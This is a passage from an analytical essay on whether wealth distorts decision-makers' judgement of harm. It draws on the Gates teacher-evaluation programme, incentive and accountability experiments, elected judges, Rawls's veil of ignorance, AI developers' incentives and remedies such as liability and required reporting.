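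There were a few exceptions. High school English results improved in Pittsburgh and in the charter schools, but the charter schools' maths results for younger pupils got worse. *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* (2018), a post on the education researcher Jay Greene's blog, calls the report's summary too polite and the full results generally "null to negative".

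Even if the ratings had been perfect, the dismissals could have achieved little. Researchers often estimate that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises pupils' scores by roughly 0.15 standard deviations in a year. The worst 1% of teachers are about 2.7 standard deviations below average, so replacing them with average ones would raise a site's average score by roughly 0.01 × 2.7 × 0.15, or 0.004 standard deviations. A typical pupil would overtake about two in every thousand others. Giving every pupil a teacher from the top quarter would do nearly fifty times as much, but only a quarter of teachers are that good, so the schools would have to find many more of them.

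The plan was also based partly on the belief that poor minority pupils were missing out on good teachers, but at these sites their access to good teaching was already about the same as other pupils' when the programme began.

Stecher and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure, including "a flawed theory of action" and incomplete implementation. A plan that schools will not carry out is flawed, even if its defenders can say that incomplete implementation left it untested. A head teacher who rates a colleague as ineffective has to face that colleague the next morning, and in a poor district may struggle to find anyone better. The plan's designers had neither problem. Scott thought distant planners miss this kind of local detail, but the evaluation cannot show that it caused the failure.

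Teachers overrated the plan too, even though they worked in classrooms every day. In Tampa's district, 90% of teachers agreed that outstanding teachers should get extra pay, but only 32% said their own pay system motivated them to teach better. Most teachers across the sites thought the evaluations had helped them improve, but the test results gave little sign of it.

The programme's funding is better evidence for the argument about insulation. The programme cost $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million. Most of the other $360 million came from the sites' own budgets, federal grants and local sources. Gates had already given his share away, so the failure could not make him poorer.

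But his foundation itself asked for the six-year evaluation, and the researchers published their findings. A donor who surrounds himself with people who agree with him does not usually ask for a study like this and let the results be made public.

### How much harm did the school projects do?

Doctorow says Gates promoted charter schools as a replacement for public ones, and calls this work a catastrophe that wrecked the educational chances of a generation. He does not discuss the teacher programme. He thinks that Gates, who went to a private school, cares less about education than about getting rid of teachers' unions.

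The evaluation found that the programme was expensive and that pupils at the seven sites did only about as well as similar pupils elsewhere. The main loss was therefore the money and time that the schools could have spent on something else. The programme also does not fit Doctorow's account of Gates's motives very well, because it put money into three ordinary public school districts and the teachers' union in Tampa's district supported it.

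The evaluation could have missed a wider harm, though. Three of the four states introduced their own rules for evaluating teachers during the same years, so the comparison schools were trying something similar. If such rules harmed schools everywhere, the seven sites would still look no worse than their neighbours. Bleiberg and colleagues later examined teacher-evaluation reforms across 44 states and found almost no effect on pupils' results, which makes a large hidden harm unlikely.

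In a 2023 national study, CREDO, a research centre at Stanford, found that charter school pupils learned slightly more on average than similar pupils in nearby public schools, equivalent to 16 extra school days a year in reading and six in maths. Pupils at online charter schools learned far less. The averages do not support Doctorow's claim about a generation, though he could fairly object to the worst charter schools and to the closing of public schools that families wanted to keep.

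His complaint about power still holds. Gates had no background in education, and few people without his money could have persuaded three school districts to change how they hire, pay and dismiss teachers.

### Simple measures that worked

Gates's 2009 talk also covered malaria, and he had no more personal experience of the disease in a poor village than of teaching. But a simple fix does help against it. Randomised trials in Africa have found that insecticide-treated bed nets cut deaths among young children by about a sixth. Vaccines, which his foundation has also paid for on a huge scale, have done even more, and vaccination eradicated smallpox.

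Gates may have judged nets and vaccines more accurately than the teacher programme because other people had already tested them. There was much less evidence for the teacher programme, and Stecher and colleagues note that the sites had few successful models to copy.

Giving poor people cash is simpler still, but critics had good reason to worry that it might raise prices for neighbours who received nothing. Egger and colleagues tested this in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. The neighbours also spent more, because the recipients bought things from local businesses.

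Neither these successes nor the teacher programme shows whether the fourth premise is true, because anyone can pick examples of rich people's successes or failures once the results are known. To learn whether rich donors choose worse remedies, we need to compare how often their remedies fail with how often other people's do.

Education programmes fail most of the time. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit group, reviewed 90 programmes that the federal government's education research institute had tested in randomised trials. About 90% had weak effects or none. Suppose that 90% of school programmes in general disappoint, and a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that the figure for billionaires' programmes is 95% rather than 90%. Learning that one billionaire's programme failed should raise that chance to only about 51%.

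The list also depends on when the critic writes it. Before the teacher programme, the Gates Foundation had spent heavily on replacing large high schools with small ones. In January 2009 Gates wrote that many of the small schools had not significantly improved their pupils' achievement, and the foundation had by then changed course. A critic writing that year would have listed small schools among Gates's failures, and Gates would probably have agreed. Researchers at MDRC, a non-profit that evaluates social programmes, later compared New York teenagers who had won or lost admission lotteries for the city's small schools, and found that the schools had raised graduation rates by roughly seven to ten percentage points.

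A fairer test would sample projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would include projects on similar problems backed by rich donors, governments and small charities, and record what each backer expected. If rich donors overrate simple fixes more than other backers do, their results should fall further short of their predictions.

### Mars and artificial intelligence

Some of the plans that critics mock most have no results yet. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires treat every problem as one that technology can solve. His examples include Elon Musk's plan for a city on Mars, as insurance against disaster on Earth, and Sam Altman's expectation that artificial intelligence will help fix the climate. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, points out that Mars has dangerous radiation, poisonous soil and no breathable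 air. He argues that Earth would be an easier place to live even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He thinks politics is the main obstacle to action on the climate, and that more capable AI would not resolve it.

The founders would deny that they are offering simple fixes. Musk has said that a Mars settlement should take less than 1% of the world's resources, leaving the rest for problems on Earth. Altman wrote in 2024 that the great achievements he expects from AI, including fixing the climate, will come incrementally. Their defenders add that experts also doubted reusable rockets, which Musk's company SpaceX has since landed hundreds of times.

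That success was chosen as an example with hindsight, just as critics choose their examples of failure. It also came in a field where mistakes were hard to miss, because the engineers knew within minutes whether a rocket had landed or exploded. If Musk is wrong about Mars, he may never find out, because a settlement could depend on supplies from Earth for generations before anyone learned whether it could survive without them.

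## When exposure distorts judgement and insulation improves it

People who judge harm badly when it falls on others won't necessarily judge it well when it falls on themselves, because they also misjudge things for other reasons. Anyone who hopes that a rich man would see risks more clearly if he had to share the losses is assuming that exposure to harm improves judgement.

### A month's income for a right answer

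Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people make fewer mistakes when a lot of money depends on the answer. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several kinds of puzzle that most people get wrong. In one, the task is to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive at a screening at age 40. At that age, 1% of women screened have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also comes back positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. The answer is about 8%, and people usually guess far higher. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without it, so only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

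Another puzzle shows four cards, marked 3, 8, green and brown. The student must turn over only the cards that could disprove the claim that every even number has green on its back. These are the 8 and the brown card, but many people choose the green one. In a third, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, though 10 is the answer that comes to mind.

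Each student did one kind of puzzle for no reward and then another kind for a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

| Puzzle | Correct for $1.30 | Correct for $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, or a similar question | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer test, or a similar question, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
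| The same, in numbers of people, with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Four cards with numbers and colours | 19% | 14% |
| Four cards about under-age drinkers in a bar | 59% | 62% |

Students playing for the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on each question, so they were clearly trying. But only the improvement in the top row was too large to put down to chance. The larger bonus also did not reduce *anchoring*, the habit of letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. For example, students guessed how many minutes light takes to get from the Sun to Jupiter after comparing the answer with a number they knew came from their phone number and year of birth. That number influenced their guesses as much when the bonus was $130 as when it was $1.30.

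Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people reject a tempting first answer but does not give them a method they don't know. An expert panel of 68 economists and Harvard students overestimated the effect of money, expecting the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter over the small one.

A landlord who had to pay his tenants' medical bills might likewise think harder about his boilers and still get the risk wrong. Unlike the students, he could ask an engineer for advice. The students worked alone, had less than two hours and could not learn from one mistake before making the next, so the experiment probably understates how much exposure can improve the judgement of people who have time and can get help. The students also risked missing a windfall rather than losing their own savings.

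### Having to explain yourself

People can also be exposed to blame. Psychologists call the expectation that you will have to justify yourself to someone *accountability*. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that it can weaken people's biases, make no difference or make them worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to improve judgement, people need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they need to respect their audience without knowing its views. It also helps if they think the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

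*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and university tuition fees. Some people answered in confidence. Others expected to defend their opinions to a stranger, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and the other half did so afterwards.

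People who knew the stranger's politics moved their own opinions towards the stranger's. People who did not know, and had not yet given an opinion, thought in a more balanced way and anticipated objections. Those who had already given an opinion put their effort into defending it.

A donor who announces a scheme and then faces hostile questions is in the last of these positions. Tetlock and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Henry Ford also put more money into a failing plantation, though he had no reason to fear for his job.

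Holding people accountable for how they decide may affect their choices differently from holding them accountable for the outcome. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for a client. Those who expected to explain the likely outcome took more of the risks that would probably profit them and cost their client money than those who expected to explain their reasoning. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither kind of accountability stopped self-interest from biasing people's moral judgements.

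Most laboratory studies favour holding people accountable for their reasoning rather than for outcomes, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that this applies to real organisations. In the laboratory, people rarely know what reasoning their evaluator wants, so they have to think. But an employee who knows the approved procedure can follow it without thinking and blame it if things go wrong.

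The best evidence that accountability for results can help comes from a much longer experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters who were accountable did better than those who were not, and those judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their methods. The gap grew over time.

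Unlike the Nairobi students, these forecasters found out whether they had been right and could do better on later questions. In Robin Hogarth's terms, they were learning in a kind setting, while a factory owner whose waste causes cancer after twenty years is in a wicked one, even if he has to pay for the harm.

### Inventors who harmed themselves

The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier built a rocket-powered car, train and plane in the 1920s. In 1930, when he was 35, one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him. Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who developed leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from it, though he insisted it was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and later died of colon cancer.

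Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use these examples in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, they argue that artificial intelligence much more capable than people would kill everyone. Many readers ask why anyone would build it, since the developers would die too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that brilliant people have often harmed themselves by mistake, so the developers' willingness to go ahead does not show that building it is safe.

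They are right about that, but we can't tell from these examples how often exposure fails. We remember Valier because he died, and nobody has a list of the engineers whose fear of an explosion kept them alive. Valier's death also seems to have taught his apprentice, who developed better safety precautions.

It also isn't clear that all three men misjudged the danger. Valier may have known the odds and accepted them. Fisher's death from colon cancer is weak evidence that he was wrong about smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares report that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers. If smoking causes all of that difference, the chance that it caused any one long-term smoker's colon cancer is 0.39/1.39, or 28%.

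Midgley's case suggests that exposure can even worsen judgement. A man who has breathed lead for years has a strong reason to hope it is harmless, besides any money he makes from it. He would find the danger harder to admit than a visitor to his laboratory would.

Many AI developers admit the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". They point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that developers have got used to talking about enormous risks and do not fully feel what they say, but acknowledge that this is a guess about other people's minds.

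They give less weight to the simpler explanation that each developer expects someone else to build the technology anyway. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster if she works on it and a 19.99% chance if she resigns. Resigning would improve her chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, and she would give up a large salary. She may be completely exposed to the disaster and right about the odds, but her exposure gives her little reason to stop because she has so little control over the outcome.

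### Judges who cannot lose their jobs

For some decisions, societies choose people with nothing at stake. American federal judges hold office for life, and Congress may not cut their pay. Most state judges have less protection. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) counted 39 states in which trial judges had to stand for re-election.

Elections appear to make judges sentence more harshly. *Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that judges in Washington State gave sentences for serious crimes that were about 10% longer at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning. A robber who would have got ten years just after an election might get eleven just before the next one. If the date is the only difference, at least one of those sentences is wrong, though the study does not show which.

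Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, added seven states to the four that earlier researchers had studied and found that the strength of the cycle varied a great deal between states. It seems to depend on whether sitting judges usually face a challenger. This fits the idea that judges respond to the risk of losing their jobs, since an unopposed election carries little risk.

Appeals against death sentences show a similar pattern. According to the news site IVN, appointed judges reversed 26% of the death sentences they reviewed over fifteen years, compared with 15% for judges who faced a yes-or-no vote on keeping their seat and 11% for judges who ran against opponents. Some of this gap may come from other differences between states that elect judges and those that appoint them, such as how popular the death penalty is.

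In *Over-Accountability*, the legal scholars Gersen and Stephenson describe the wider problem of officials making worse decisions because they are more answerable to the public. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite evidence that central banks manage the trade-off between inflation and unemployment better when they are more independent of politicians. But they also warn that intelligence analysts with the job security of tenured professors might start writing only for each other.

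Judges are protected from voters, but they usually have to hear both sides, give reasons and accept that a higher court may overrule them. This is close to the kind of accountability that Tetlock recommends. Hearing both sides also makes up for a weakness of insulation. A judge with no stake in a case has no selfish reason to investigate it, but the two sides do, and they bring her the evidence.

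The old rule that no one may judge their own case has the same purpose. James Madison wrote in 1787 that a man's interest would certainly bias his judgement and might well corrupt his integrity, the same two faults critics find in the rich. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned an Ohio man's conviction for possessing alcohol because the village mayor who tried him received $12 in costs that he would not have received for an acquittal.

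The rule also excludes people who have suffered. A woman whose house was burgled knows better than the judge what the burglary did to her. The court asks her to testify but does not let her choose the sentence. John Dewey's comparison with the pinching shoe allows for the same division, since the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches but the shoemaker may know better how to fix it.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

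In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and human psychology, but they do not know whether they are rich or talented, or what they want from life, so they cannot choose rules that favour themselves.

Rawls meant this for the main institutions of a society, but the river example shows how it works on a smaller scale. The factory's dye costs the villagers $500,000 a year, and a treatment plant would cost the owner $200,000. Suppose there are 99 villagers and one owner, and you have an equal chance of being any of them. You would lose $5,000 on average without the plant and $2,000 with it, so you would want the plant even if you were entirely selfish.

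The economist John Harsanyi defended this way of reasoning from equal chances. Rawls rejected it and thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. His view leads to the same answer here, as long as the owner would still be richer than the villagers after paying for the plant.

Behind the veil, even a selfish person gives everyone's losses equal weight, so *w* is in effect 1. But the veil doesn't correct errors in *H*, the estimate of the harm. If everyone wrongly believed that the dye did only $50,000 of damage, they would put the average loss without the plant at $500 and would all refuse to build it.

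The veil of ignorance is only partly a case for insulation, because the people behind it will have to live in the society they choose. They do not know what position they will hold, so any of that society's losses could fall on them.

### Foundations that answer to nobody

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, defends a kind of insulation that only the rich can buy. In a 2013 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he argues that charitable foundations can support democracy in two ways. They pay for public goods that the government would not choose (his *pluralism argument*), and they can take risks on social experiments over a longer period than businesses or elected officials can (his *discovery argument*).

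The Rockefeller Foundation's work on wheat in Mexico is a good example of discovery. The research began in 1943, but the country did not grow enough wheat to feed itself until the mid-1950s, so a politician facing an election in 1946 would have had little to show voters. *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, a response to Reich in Boston Review, agrees that foundations can run long experiments that impatient voters and shareholders might not tolerate.

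Reich has reservations about foundations in general. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his reply to his critics in Boston Review, he calls them "institutional oddities" in a democracy because they lack accountability, have special tax advantages and amplify the voices of the rich across generations. He also notes that almost all the critics who discussed foundations' performance were sceptical of it. Another response in Boston Review, *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, suggests that the two benefits may reduce the harm that such plutocratic institutions do to democracy, but only somewhat.

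The discovery argument requires only that rich donors have different ideas from the government and enough time to try them, not that they have good judgement. But a foundation can persist with a bad idea for as long as with a good one, so society gains from its freedom only if someone measures the results and the foundation ends programmes whose results are poor. Reich's argument is therefore stronger for a foundation that pays for independent evaluations, as the Gates Foundation did with its teacher programme, than for one that reports only its successes.

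### The shelter down the road

A homeowner who opposes a nearby homeless shelter has the opposite problem from an insulated donor, because he would have to live with the result. Suppose a city wants to open a shelter for 50 people on a street of 20 houses. The houses would lose $4,000 each in value, or $80,000 in all, and the shelter would be worth $10,000 to each person who slept there, or $500,000 in all. The homeowner knows the street better than anyone at the city council, but he has a selfish reason to object because he would lose $4,000 and gain nothing.

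If he had his figures right, though, he would oppose the shelter only if he valued a stranger's dollar at less than one cent of his own money. His opposition is easier to explain if he overestimates the harm. If he thinks that each house will lose $40,000, he will put the street's total loss at $800,000, and he would oppose the shelter even if he cared about everyone equally.

A homeowner has good reason to be nervous about a shelter opening nearby. The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners fight changes nearby because most of their wealth is in one house and they cannot insure it against a decline in the neighbourhood. A very rich neighbour might dislike the shelter just as much, but he could consider it calmly because less of his wealth would be at risk, and this might improve his judgement.

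### Matching the decider's stake to everyone else's

The factory owner bears too little of the harm he causes, while the homeowner shares in the harm but not in the benefit. To predict whether a selfish person will decide well, we need to know his share of both the harm and the benefit.

Let *B* be the total benefit of a decision and *b* the share of it that goes to the decider. As before, *H* is the total harm, *s* is the decider's share of the harm, and *w* is the weight he gives to other people's dollars. He will go ahead if

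*B* × [*b* + *w* × (1 − *b*)] > *H* × [*s* + *w* × (1 − *s*)]

If *b* equals *s*, the two brackets are equal and cancel out. He then goes ahead whenever the benefit is greater than the harm, as an impartial person would. This holds whether his share of each is 1% or 50%.

| Decider | Share of the benefit | Share of the harm | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who discharges dye | All | None | Too willing |
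| Homeowner near the shelter | None | One-twentieth | Too unwilling |
| Judge with a job for life | None | None | Neither, but little selfish reason to investigate |
| Person behind the veil | Equal chance of anyone's | Equal chance of anyone's | Neither |
| Developer of an AI that might kill everyone | More than most people's | The same as everyone's | Too willing |

The last row helps explain why the danger to the developers themselves may not protect the rest of us. In a disaster, they would die like everyone else, but if things go well, they may also gain fortunes and fame. Someone whose only expected gain is slightly cheaper software has much less reason to accept the same risk.

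Matching stakes corrects the weight people give to a harm, but even people with perfectly matched stakes can misjudge how large the harm is, as the Nairobi students did with the cancer test. The formula also adds up dollars, which hides how much more the same loss hurts a poor person than a rich one, as in the coin toss.

### Three ways to change who bears the cost

People who want to correct the judgement of the rich usually propose making them pay for the harm they cause, giving those harmed a say, or requiring reports on the results. The three owners in the river example would each respond differently to these measures.

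| | Owner must pay for the harm | Villagers vote on the discharge | Owner must publish figures on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise it mainly addresses | Wealth removes the cost of failure | Deciders underweight harm to others | Deciders lack information about their mistakes |
| Indifferent owner | Builds the plant | Builds if the villagers outvote him | Publishes the figures and carries on |
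| Ignorant owner | Has a reason to find out, then builds | Hears from the villagers | Learns of the damage and builds if he cares |
| Owner who underestimates the harm | Waits until the bills arrive | Builds if the villagers outvote him | Corrects his estimate or disputes the figures |

Liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for harm, works well against indifference, even in a very rich owner, when preventing the harm costs less than the damages. The main objection is that liability, like other kinds of exposure, deters only people who see the danger. An owner who underestimates the damages at $50,000 will not spend $200,000 to prevent the harm. The bank chiefs who lost their own money in 2008 do not seem to have expected their losses.

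A vote, or a seat on the board that grants the permit, does not depend on the owner's judgement. It also gives him information he might not otherwise get, which is part of Elizabeth Anderson's case for including the people a decision affects. But those people may have mismatched stakes of their own. The villagers would pay nothing towards the plant, so selfish villagers would vote for it even if the dye did only $20,000 of damage. The homeowner would vote to block the shelter, while the people who need it may have no vote because they live in another district.

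Giving each side a seat would balance these interests better, but could make agreement harder. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that negotiators who have to justify a deal to the people they represent have more trouble compromising, probably because they want to look tough.

Required reporting is the mildest of the three, since it leaves the decision with the owner. It could also help with the fourth premise, because a donor who has to publish what his scheme achieved will find it harder to keep overrating it. Reports can influence even people who don't care about the harm. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) argues that people may behave better just because others can see what they do.

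The main objection is that people learn to improve the figures instead of the results. A law passed in 2002 required American schools to report their pupils' reading and maths scores, and penalised schools that fell short. Gill and colleagues found that many schools cut back on other subjects and spent more time practising for the tests, and that a few teachers and principals cheated. Most studies still found that some schools, grades or subjects had improved. Companies also manipulate their figures. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose every year, changed shipment dates and paid in advance for services to make growth look steady.

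The factory owner could do this too. If he had to report only the colour of the river, he could switch to a colourless dye that was just as poisonous. He would find it harder to manipulate a count of sick villagers, especially if the count came from a clinic he did not fund.
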